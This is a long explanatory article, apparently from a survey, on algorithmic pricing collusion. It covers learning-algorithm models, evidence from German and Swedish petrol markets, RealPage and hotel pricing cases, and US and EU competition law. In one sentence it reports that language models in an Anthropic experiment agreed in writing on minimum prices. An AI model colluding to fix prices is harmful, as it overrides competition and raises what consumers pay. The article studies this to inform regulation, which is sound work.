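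In the simplest market, one buyer will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper of two sellers, who have no costs. Competition would push the price almost to zero. Suppose seller A installs a low-regret algorithm, and seller B then picks a random price between 0 and 1 every round, ignoring A. If A charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = ½, so A's algorithm learns to charge ½ in almost every round. A then earns about ¼ per round on average. B makes the sale whenever its price is below ½ and earns about ⅛ on average. The buyer pays about ⅜ on average.

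B can earn more by choosing high prices more often. Suppose B's price is above p with probability c/p, for every p between c and 1. A then earns c at any price in that range, so it gains nothing by charging less. B needs only a tiny adjustment to make a price just below 1 the best choice for A. B then earns

c × ln(1/c),

which is highest when c = 1/e. Each seller earns 1/e, or 0.37, and the buyer pays an average of 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found approximately the same results numerically for up to 200 possible prices.

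They also prove, more generally, that if B does at least as well as it would by choosing prices at random, both sellers are guaranteed a share of the monopoly profit that does not shrink to zero as the price grid becomes finer. The guaranteed share is small, though, at only about 1 per cent for B under random pricing.

A stricter standard, called no swap regret, requires that A could not have earned much more by replacing one of its prices with another throughout. If A's algorithm meets this standard, it forms an approximate equilibrium with B's best fixed mix of prices, meaning that neither seller could gain much by installing any other algorithm. This contradicts the view of Harrington and of Calvano and colleagues that high prices require either punishment or a failure to maximise profit.

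Whether this outcome is free of threats depends on how a threat is defined. Once A has learned to charge almost 1, B could earn more by always charging slightly less, but only until A learned to lower its price too. A's algorithm contains no rule for punishing B, but B's high prices are profitable only because of how A would react. According to Bichler and colleagues, Hartline (2026) argues that some high-price outcomes are better described as non-competitive behaviour by one firm than as collusion.

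Prices become competitive in this market if both sellers use one of the common low-regret algorithms that rarely choose a price that has clearly done worse in the past. The high prices arise because only one seller learns this way and the other takes advantage of it.

B could not do this in the prisoner's dilemma. In the running example, the low price always earns A at least 10 a round more than the high price, so A learns to charge it whatever B does. If B charges the high price with probability y, B then earns 12y + 25(1 − y), which is highest at y = 0. B can influence A only if A's best price depends on B's, and a dominant action rules that out.

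### Which findings carry over

| Finding from the two-price game | With many prices |
|---|---|
| Patient Q-learners with a memory can reach high prices | Carries over, including with up to four firms |
| Collusion increases with the discount factor | Largely carries over, but the change is gradual and partial collusion is possible |
| Q-learners with a fixed partner seldom learn grim trigger | Carries over; they usually cut prices briefly and then return to the old level |
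| Win-stay, lose-shift is a common collusive strategy | Carries over to Werner's six-price market; with 15 prices, strategies vary too much to fit one description |
| Many cooperating pairs miss more profitable strategies | Carries over; researchers disagree about how much profit they miss |
| Memoryless Q-learners can cooperate | Depends on starting estimates and exploration; they came close to competing in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues |
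| Two UCB sellers keep prices high | Carries over when payoffs vary little |
| A seller with low regret almost always charges the low price | Does not carry over; a rival can make high prices its best response |
| People cooperate more than Q-learners in most games | Does not carry over to Werner's market with two sellers |
| Exact conditions for cooperation in terms of T, R, P and S | Do not carry over directly, because many prices give more than four payoffs |

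## What do real markets show?

The most direct evidence comes from German petrol stations. In small local markets, profit margins rose where every station seemed to have adopted pricing software, but not where only some had. The prisoner's dilemma would predict this pattern. However, the data do not show whether the stations' programs learned independently of each other, and the pricing software that researchers have identified in other markets mostly follows fixed rules.

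### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies the German petrol market around 2017, when pricing software became widely available there. German stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time since 2013, so the researchers had the stations' prices, but no list of which stations used software.

They inferred adoption from changes in how each station set its prices. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a shorter article, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The four markers are how often a station changes its price each day, how quickly it responds to rivals, how it reacts to crude oil price shocks, and how it reacts to local weather. For each marker, the researchers found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most abruptly. A single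 abrupt change could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if the changes in at least two markers occurred within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test. Most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when its local market is changing for other reasons. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes adoption more likely but should not affect a station's margin in any other way. They chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise the software for all its stations, and that decision should not depend on conditions at any one of them.

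Measured this way, adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40 per cent, compared with markets where no station adopted. The summary of a later talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30 per cent.

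An earlier draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) gives more detail for markets with one or two stations.

| Stations in the local market | Stations that adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | No significant change |
| Two | One | No change |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 per cent |

The draft used three markers instead of four, classified 30 per cent of stations as adopters and found an average increase of 9 per cent. The estimated size of the effect therefore depends on how researchers infer adoption, but both versions show the contrast between partial and full adoption.

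### How well the pattern fits the game

In the running example, a seller that charges the high price while its rival charges the low one earns 12, less than the 25 it would earn by also charging the low price. A station whose rival keeps undercutting it therefore has no reason to keep its price high, even if its software learns perfectly. In Werner's laboratory market, too, replacing one of two people with an algorithm raised prices only slightly, while replacing both raised them a great deal.

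The 2021 draft also reports that once both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to respond to the other's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues take these changes as evidence that the algorithms had learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

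Quick responses matter most when punishment is brief. Suppose two very patient sellers charge the high price and punish undercutting with one round at the low price. An undercutter gains 10 in each round before its rival responds, then loses 15 in the punishment round. It ends up 5 worse off if the rival responds after one round, but 5 better off if the response takes two rounds.

An algorithm can match a rival's price cuts quickly without learning, since a programmer can write a rule to do so. Fast matching does not prove collusion either, because a competitive seller would also follow a rival's price down.

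Margins did not change significantly at stations without local rivals, which counts against two other explanations for the higher margins. One is better forecasting, which should have helped these stations too. The other is that a brand changed its pricing policy when it introduced the software, since the instrument could not separate the effects of the two. A new policy could still explain the results if it concerned only how to treat competitors.

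The researchers may also have misidentified some adopters, because two of their four markers, the number of price changes and the speed of response, can depend on what rivals do. A manager who sets prices by hand may have to change them more often and more quickly after the station next door installs software. Some markets in which both stations seemed to adopt may therefore have had only one adopter. The instrument should reduce this problem, since a brand's overall share depends mostly on its stations elsewhere.

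Brown and MacKay (2021) show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* how differences in how quickly sellers change prices can raise prices without collusion. In the running example, suppose one seller sets its price once a week and the other's software always matches it within minutes. The slow seller earns 40 at the high price and 25 at the low one, so it chooses the high price even if the game lasts only a week. The fast seller would not gain by always undercutting, because the slow seller would then choose the low price and both would earn 25.

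Brown and MacKay found such differences in speed among five large online retailers of over-the-counter drugs. Their account fits the German results less well. As Lee summarises it, prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster technology, but German margins did not rise when only one of two stations adopted.

### Software that follows rules

The Swedish Competition Authority gathered data on the petrol market for a government inquiry, and Friberg (2024) analysed them in a background report, *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had detailed information on which Swedish station used which algorithm, and when, from 2021 to 2023, so there was no need to infer which stations used software.

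Only a handful of Swedish stations used AI. Their prices changed much more often after they adopted it, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This is consistent with the German results, because with so few AI stations, most would have had rivals without AI, and German margins did not rise in that situation either.

Rule-based software was far more common, and three of the four major chains bought theirs from outside vendors. Where a station had only one competitor within a ten-minute drive, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did. The rapid matching in Germany could therefore have come from rules rather than learning.

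Pricing software has been common among online sellers for more than a decade, but researchers describe the main early estimate of its use differently. According to Bichler and colleagues, Chen and co-authors (2016) estimated that algorithms helped set prices for about a third of Amazon's 1,600 top products by 2015. Bertrand and colleagues describe the estimate as a third of the largest third-party sellers. The two descriptions are not equivalent, because one product can have many sellers. A product might count towards the first figure even if only one of its sellers uses software, in which case two algorithms would not be competing over it.

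*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports Musolff's (2022) finding that repricing algorithms produce Edgeworth cycles, and that these cycles lead competitors to raise their prices. In an Edgeworth cycle, prices fall gradually through undercutting and then rise suddenly, a pattern that also appeared in Klein's simulations.

Simple rules can produce this result. Suppose two sellers' programs each undercut the other's last price by €1, but one also returns to €20 whenever its rival reaches €15. The sellers take turns setting prices of €20, 19, 18, 17, 16 and 15, then start again, for an average of €17.50. The rival has no rule for raising prices, but it follows the increase because undercutting €20 by €1 means charging €19. Without the reset, the sellers would undercut each other until the price reached cost.

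A person has to write the reset rule, so these programs do not find high prices by themselves. But it is easy to advise people to include one. In the experiment reported in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants designed their own pricing rules. The instructions warned that constant undercutting could start a race to the bottom, and suggested resetting the price to the maximum when it would otherwise fall too low.

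Algorithms can also lower online prices. The 2025 study of Amazon-style platforms that reports Musolff's result found evidence that prices might be lower when algorithms both set prices and bid for sponsored advertisements. One possible reason is that sellers who bid less aggressively against each other have lower advertising costs to pass on to customers.

### Independent learners and shared vendors

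The prisoner's dilemma has two players who decide separately. Competitors that buy their software from the same vendor may not be deciding separately, depending on how the software uses their data.

If one program sets both sellers' prices to maximise their joint profit, the dilemma disappears. In the running example, joint profit is 80 if both prices are high, 62 if one seller undercuts the other, and 50 if both prices are low. The program therefore chooses two high prices immediately, even if it has no memory and gives no weight to future profit. High prices in such a market would not be evidence about whether independent algorithms learn to cooperate.

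A vendor can also pool its clients' data while each copy of its program optimizes only its own client's profit. This is closer to the self-play that Bertrand and colleagues analysed, so their proof may apply better to clients of one vendor than to independent learners.

The main German finding is consistent with both independent learning and coordination through a vendor. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one vendor, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany, and Clark and Ershov acknowledge that researchers could not observe which software each station used. If two neighbouring stations used the same program, margins might have risen only when both adopted it because the program could not coordinate their prices until then.

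In the American rental market, many large landlords used software from the same vendor, RealPage. According to *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025), RealPage recommended rents based on pooled data from competitors, which allegedly let landlords raise rents in lockstep. Even if the effect on rents was large, this is a poor test of the game's predictions about independent learners, because the landlords relied on a shared vendor.

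Landlords can reject a recommendation, so the outcome also depends on people. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found that many participants in a laboratory experiment chose to delegate pricing to an algorithm. When they had that option, prices were higher in the first repeated game but declined in later ones as participants overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices. This limits what simulations can predict about markets where people keep control. In Germany, by contrast, vendors told customers that a large majority of adopters let the software run without human intervention.

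Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) ask whether apartment pricing software makes pricing more efficient or helps landlords coordinate prices. Better demand forecasts should raise rents in a boom and lower them in a slump, while coordination should keep rents above the competitive level in both. A rent increase during a boom is therefore weak evidence of coordination.

Tenants could lose even if the software does not coordinate landlords. Harrington (2022) models a vendor that designs a pricing algorithm to maximise its profit from selling the algorithm. In this model, outsourcing pricing to the vendor does not reduce competition, but it makes prices respond more strongly to demand, which leaves consumers worse off. Measuring harm to customers is therefore different from measuring the cooperation studied in the prisoner's dilemma.

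### How long learning would take

Vendors disclose little about their algorithms. Clark and Ershov conclude from promotional material that much of the German software trains on past prices, sales and costs, then keeps learning from live results. They expect many of these programs to use reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. But Bichler and colleagues find little evidence that Q-learning itself is important or widespread in pricing.

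Whether live learning could produce high prices depends partly on how long it takes. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, report that German stations changed their prices more than 20 times a day before a new law took effect in April 2026. At 20 rounds a day, the 850,000 rounds that the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues needed on average to settle would take

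850,000 / 20 = 42,500 days, or about 116 years.

The table gives the same conversion for other algorithms and repricing rates. Bichler and colleagues give ten minutes as the average interval between price changes for Amazon products in 2018.

| Algorithm and training length | Every 10 minutes | 20 times a day | Once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 850,000 rounds | 16 years | 116 years | 2,300 years |
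| Frick's soft actor-critic, 50,000 rounds | 11 months | 7 years | 137 years |
| Proximal policy optimisation, 5,000 rounds | 5 weeks | 8 months | 14 years |
| Lee's language models, 30 rounds | 5 hours | 1.5 days | 1 month |

These times apply only if each new price brings useful information. Frick points out that a round must last long enough for customers to respond and for the seller to see the effect on profit. A seller that changes its price every ten minutes but makes only ten sales a day would see no sales after most changes, so the times in the first column are far too short for it.

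A firm is unlikely to let its software set random prices for as long as a Q-learner needs to explore. Frick calculates that a Q-learner in the 15-price market needs at least 67,500 rounds of random pricing to try each price 20 times in each situation, which would take about nine years at 20 rounds a day. It can't learn to collude during that time, because its rival is also picking prices at random.

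In Germany, margins began to rise about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. If prices changed about once an hour, as Frick reports for the German study, each station had about 8,760 rounds in that year, or about 1 per cent of the number the Q-learners needed.

Training on past data could have given the software a head start, but it would have learned little about how another algorithm responds to a high price, because rivals were setting prices by hand when most of those data were collected. A chain could also learn from all its stations at once. With 350 stations repricing hourly, it would collect 850,000 observations in about 100 days. Competing chains that each did this would still be independent learners, unless a shared vendor combined their data. More observations would not necessarily speed up learning proportionally, because rival algorithms must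 also adapt to each other.

People may have caused some of the delay and some of the increase. David Byrne's study of retail petrol, which EPIC's *Negotiating Coordination* (2026) summarises, describes firms that signalled to each other through prices on a shared platform. After three years of price wars and experiments, they settled into a stable pattern with growing profits. So a slow rise in margins is not in itself a sign that algorithms are learning.

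Margins can also rise faster than the slower algorithms could learn. The 2026 law lets German stations cut prices at any time but raise them only once a day, at noon. Jung and colleagues compared the two weeks before the law with the two weeks after, and found that margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant change for diesel. They had no unaffected stations to compare against, and a war in Iran had disrupted fuel prices, so the law may not have caused the whole increase. The increase was largest immediately after the law took effect and then shrank, whereas gradual learning would have made it grow.

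The law may discourage undercutting. A station that cuts its price in the afternoon cannot raise it until noon the next day, while its rivals can match the cut at once. This would make a price cut less attractive to both human managers and algorithms. The law also gives a learning algorithm only one chance a day to test whether rivals will follow a price increase, so 5,000 tests would take almost 14 years.

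## What does competition law make of collusion without communication?

Cartel law in the United States and the European Union generally does not prohibit high prices that sellers reach without agreement or contact. It therefore does not cover most of the algorithms described so far, which learn separately to charge the high price. Almost all recent cases and statutes on pricing algorithms concern sellers that share software or data. Researchers have also proposed rules for algorithms that learn independently, but in the prisoner's dilemma each rule either misses some forms of collusion or depends on information that a regulator may not have.

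### Why an agreement matters

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US cartel law since 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel pricing software, that a plaintiff must always show some form of agreement, such as a "meeting of minds". An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal in itself, so courts do not weigh its harm against possible benefits.

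Parallel prices are not enough to establish a violation of the Sherman Act, because sellers can arrive at them separately. In a market with few sellers, each may hesitate to cut its price because the others would notice and do the same. Two grim-trigger sellers that have never communicated fit this description. Their strategies are collusive by Harrington's definition but do not violate the Act. According to Bichler and colleagues, the German petrol stations' algorithms may also have learned collusive strategies, which are legal in most jurisdictions if the firms do not communicate.

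EU law is slightly broader. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. But a concerted practice still requires direct or indirect contact between the firms. A firm remains free to watch its rivals' prices and adapt to them.

The rule has a practical reason. A manager who knows that rivals will match a price cut cannot forget it, and a court could hardly order the manager to set prices as if they would not.

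### The Atlantic City hotels

In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, guests sued several casino-hotels in Atlantic City and their software supplier, Cendyn. The guests allege that each hotel continuously sent its current, non-public room rates and occupancy to Cendyn's Rainmaker program, which used all the hotels' data to recommend a rate to each. The hotels allegedly accepted 90 per cent of the recommendations. In 2022 they rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them.

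Lawyers call this arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The supplier is the hub, each hotel's contract with it is a spoke, and an agreement among the hotels themselves is the rim. The trial judge dismissed the case because the complaint did not show a rim. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed, holding that the guests had plausibly alleged an agreement because each hotel allegedly knew that its competitors were supplying the same kind of data and following the same program.

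According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court had allowed such a claim past a motion to dismiss. But the court only assumed that the allegations were true, and it drew no conclusions about how the software works, so the guests must still prove their case.

In August 2025, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a similar suit against Las Vegas hotels over their common use of pricing software (Inside Class Actions, *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims*, 2025). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging among the courts that a claim of agreement among competitors can survive if they allegedly gave the software supplier sensitive, non-public information, which it pooled to recommend prices. Without pooled data, courts would dismiss the claim.

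### Plus factors and independent bandits

Outsiders rarely have direct proof of an agreement, so courts also accept circumstantial evidence. A plaintiff who relies on it must show parallel conduct and further evidence known as plus factors. The Third Circuit names three main types. The table compares the guests' allegations with what a plaintiff could show about the running example's two bandit algorithms, which learned separately to charge the high price.

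| Plus factor | Atlantic City hotels, as alleged | Two independent bandits |
|---|---|---|
| A motive to conspire | Years of debt and weak income after the 2008 recession | Each seller earns 40 a round instead of 25 |
| Acting against one's own interest | Keeping rates high while rooms stood empty | Each seller gives up the extra 10 it would earn by undercutting |
| Signs of a traditional conspiracy | Pooled data, industry meetings, advice to avoid price wars | None |

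The motive proves little, because sellers in any prisoner's dilemma would earn more if both charged the high price. The court notes that in markets with few sellers, the first two factors may only show that the sellers depend on each other. The third factor is therefore the most important, and it is the one entirely missing for the bandits.

Douglas and colleagues say their model also lacks action against self-interest, but that is debatable. A bandit that charges the high price would earn more by undercutting, so its conduct looks irrational to someone who knows all the payoffs. The owner would defend it by pointing to the bandit's own records, in which the high price has earned about 40 and the low price about 25. Based on those records, the high price was the sensible choice.

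Casino-hotels have an extra reason to cut rates and fill their rooms, because guests also gamble. The Third Circuit took the hotels' high rates as a sign of collusion and wrote that "we can think of no other explanation". The bandit results suggest another explanation, which is that an algorithm may keep its price high because it has underestimated what undercutting would earn. This is less convincing for hotels that pooled their data through one supplier. But if each seller used its own software, the failure to undercut would be much weaker evidence of an agreement.

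Collusion would be easier to prosecute if the algorithms exchanged messages. The language models in Anthropic's experiment agreed on minimum prices in writing, which left evidence that bandit algorithms do not leave. A court would still have to decide whether a program's promise counts as its owner's, which was not at issue in the hotel case.

### The RealPage settlement

The best-known US case also concerns shared data. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, the largest American supplier of software for setting apartment rents. They alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data through the software and use it to align their rents. RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

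According to the television station WSOC-TV, RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case was still active after the approval. In a separate private case, a court approved settlements that will pay renters nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) distinguishes between training RealPage's software and running it. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' non-public data when its software recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) also bars RealPage from discouraging landlords from rejecting a recommendation. The software may accept recommendations automatically only within limits each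 landlord has set.

These terms make it harder for one supplier to coordinate rents, but they would not stop separate algorithms from learning to keep rents high. RealPage may still use public data, including advertised rents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a Q-learner that remembers one round needs only its rival's last price to punish an undercut, and a bandit does not need even that.

One term does address a risk found in the learning experiments. When a building has too little data of its own, RealPage can use an invented curve to estimate how demand or supply responds to rent. It may no longer use the same curve for competing owners in the same metropolitan area, which could align their rents. Identical starting information also kept the two UCB sellers moving together. Separate curves would make the landlords' programs less alike, although Douglas and colleagues found that small differences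 between algorithms often fail to prevent collusion.

### New York and California

New York has gone further than the settlement, but only for rents. Its law took effect on 15 December 2025, and Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) calls it the first state law to bar the use of algorithms to set rents. The New York State Senate's summary (2025) describes a narrower ban on helping landlords agree not to compete, including by supplying software that performs "a coordinating function" among them.

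The most important change is that the law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents with prohibited software as having made an unlawful agreement. A plaintiff therefore does not need to prove a meeting of minds. The law would probably not apply to a program that learns only from one landlord's own results, because such a program does not coordinate landlords. By December 2025, several lawsuits were challenging New York's new pricing laws on constitutional and other grounds.

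The California Legislature's *AB 325*, a 2025 law, applies to every industry but keeps the requirement of an agreement. It forbids firms to use or supply a "common pricing algorithm" in carrying out an agreement that restrains trade. Ziser Smith explains in *AB 325 and SB 763* that such an algorithm must have at least two users. The law also prohibits coercing another firm into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. It does not affect firms that use their own proprietary pricing tools, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

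AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. A complaint must make an agreement plausible, but it does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could help a plaintiff get past a motion to dismiss even if the sellers' algorithms had learned separately. The plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement, and should lose because there was none.

### The European Commission's guidelines

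Article 102 of the EU treaty, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, does not require an agreement. Several firms can hold such a position together. On 3 September 2026 the European Commission adopted guidelines that explain when it will treat them as doing so. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026) summarises the conditions:

- The firms can settle on a common price or policy. Algorithms from a platform or outside supplier can help them do this.
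- Each can see whether the others are keeping to it, which AI can make easier.
- A credible deterrent keeps them from deviating. The prospect of a return to ordinary competition is enough.
- Rivals and customers are too weak to disrupt the arrangement.

This is much closer to the strategy definition of collusion than to the agreement test. Two sellers that have separately learned grim trigger could meet all four conditions, since their deterrent is a return to competition, but two memoryless sellers could not, because neither would punish the other for undercutting.

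Even so, the guidelines would not make the grim-trigger sellers' high prices illegal. Holding a dominant position is lawful, and the guidelines cover only conduct that shuts out competitors. If the sellers only charged high prices, the Commission would have to bring a different kind of case and show that the prices themselves were an abuse. The Culled Criterion notes that the Commission has rarely used Article 102 against firms that coordinate tacitly, although according to the guidelines, wider use of algorithms may lead to more findings against such firms.

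### Rules for algorithms that learn independently

Three proposals would apply to algorithms even without an agreement. Harrington would ban pricing rules that reward and punish rivals. Brown and MacKay would bar algorithms from basing their prices on competitors' prices. Jason Hartline and his co-authors would audit an algorithm's data to check whether the algorithm has low regret. The table shows how each proposal would deal with four ways the two sellers in the running example could keep the high price.

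| How the sellers keep the high price | Ban on rewarding and punishing | Ban on using rivals' prices | Regret audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger based on the rival's last price | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Win-stay, lose-shift based on the seller's own profit | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Bandits or memoryless Q-learners | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| One program that sets both prices | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

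Harrington argued in 2018 that a court can test how a program would respond to a price cut, but not what a manager intends to do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, such a ban would leave the low price as the only equilibrium outcome. Of the sixteen strategies with a memory of one round, only four ignore the rival's last action: always cooperate, always defect, repeat one's own last action, and switch every round. If a rival uses any of these, a seller cannot influence the rival's prices and so does best by always charging the low price.

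But the ban would not guarantee that algorithms reach this equilibrium. Two sellers that each repeat their own last action will stay at the high price if they start there. Like the CURB training method, the ban would not prevent seeming collusion.

Brown and MacKay aim their proposal at the price increases they trace to fast sellers matching slow sellers' prices. If the fast seller could not base its price on its rival's, the slow seller in the running example could no longer count on a match, so it would return to the low price.

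The proposed ban works less well against sellers that learn from their own profits, because in this game a seller can work out its rival's price from its own profit. A seller can play win-stay, lose-shift without looking at its rival's price, by repeating its own price after earning 40 or 50 and changing it after earning 12 or 25. The ban would be harder to get around in a market with unpredictable demand, where profits would reveal less about rivals.

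A more fundamental objection, from Douglas and colleagues, is that their bandits can collude without any information about rivals. The ban could even do harm, because it would deny sellers information that helped Asker and colleagues' memoryless algorithms compete.

### Auditing regret

The result of the regret audit does not depend on how the sellers keep prices high. If both always charge the high price, each has a regret of 10 a round, whether they have learned grim trigger, know nothing about each other or use the same program. The audit by Hartline and his co-authors would therefore detect seeming collusion as well as genuine collusion, but regret is difficult to measure.

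An auditor has to know what the low price would have earned, and a bandit's own averages can mislead. The 2024 version of the audit solves this by requiring algorithms to choose every price with some probability. If two sellers do so independently, their records show that undercutting is profitable, as the ε-greedy bandits' records did.

The 2024 method requires an algorithm to make random choices, so it cannot audit a UCB algorithm, which makes none. The 2025 version drops this requirement and assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, so gaps in the data count against the seller.

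Costs are a bigger problem. Suppose each unit costs a seller €1, the high price is €5 and the low price is €3.50. The seller sells 10 units when both sellers charge the high price and would sell 20 if it undercut, which gives the usual profits of 40 and 50. Now suppose it tells the auditor that its cost is €2. Its profit at the high price appears to be 10 × 3 = 30, and undercutting appears to earn 20 × 1.50 = 30. Its measured regret disappears, although its conduct has not changed.

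Hartline and his co-authors acknowledge that sellers could pass the audit by pretending to have higher costs, and suggest that the regulator consider only costs that are reasonable for the industry. In this example, the regulator would have to know the cost to within €1. That may be possible for petrol, which has a published wholesale price, but much harder for a hotel room or an online service.

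The regulator would also have to audit every seller. In the market with many prices studied by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, seller A had low regret and would pass the audit, yet it charged nearly the monopoly price of 1 because seller B's pricing made that A's best choice. B would fail the audit because it earned 0.37 a round when it could have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less than A, which gave it a regret of about 0.63.

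### The case for keeping the law as it is

Sceptics doubt that any of these rules is needed. Douglas and colleagues cite Veljanovski (2022), who argues that algorithmic collusion is not a legitimate antitrust concern and that existing EU law can adapt to any cases. Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, made a similar point in 2017. She asked whether "a guy named Bob" could collect confidential price strategies from every firm in a market and then tell them all how to price. If Bob may not do it, she said, an algorithm probably may not either. The Third Circuit quoted her with approval.

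Authorities have applied existing competition law to some cases involving pricing software. Bichler and colleagues describe a British investigation of online poster sellers that used simple pricing algorithms to carry out a cartel on Amazon. Ordinary cartel law applied because the sellers had agreed to coordinate their prices. The Atlantic City ruling applies the Sherman Act of 1890 to pricing software.

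New rules could also prohibit useful behaviour. Sellers often respond to a rival's discount by lowering their own prices, and a broad ban on using competitors' prices would stop their software from doing so. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that supported the hotels in court, warned against treating the use of common tools as a conspiracy. It asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas.

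The Third Circuit answered that the hotels had allegedly done much more, by pooling confidential data and relying on a single program to coordinate their rates. This distinction is sensible, but it leaves out the important case of two sellers that separately install the same UCB algorithm. Like the petrol stations with identical spreadsheets, these sellers exchange no data and coordinate nothing, yet they end up charging the high price in the prisoner's dilemma.

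Existing law can adapt to new ways of making an agreement, but not to collusion without one. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on independent collusion being rare or short-lived in practice. The slow learning of Q-learners supports this argument, as does the tendency of collusion to collapse when trained algorithms meet new rivals. The rise in German petrol margins may count against it, but researchers do not know whether the petrol stations' programs learned separately or shared a supplier.
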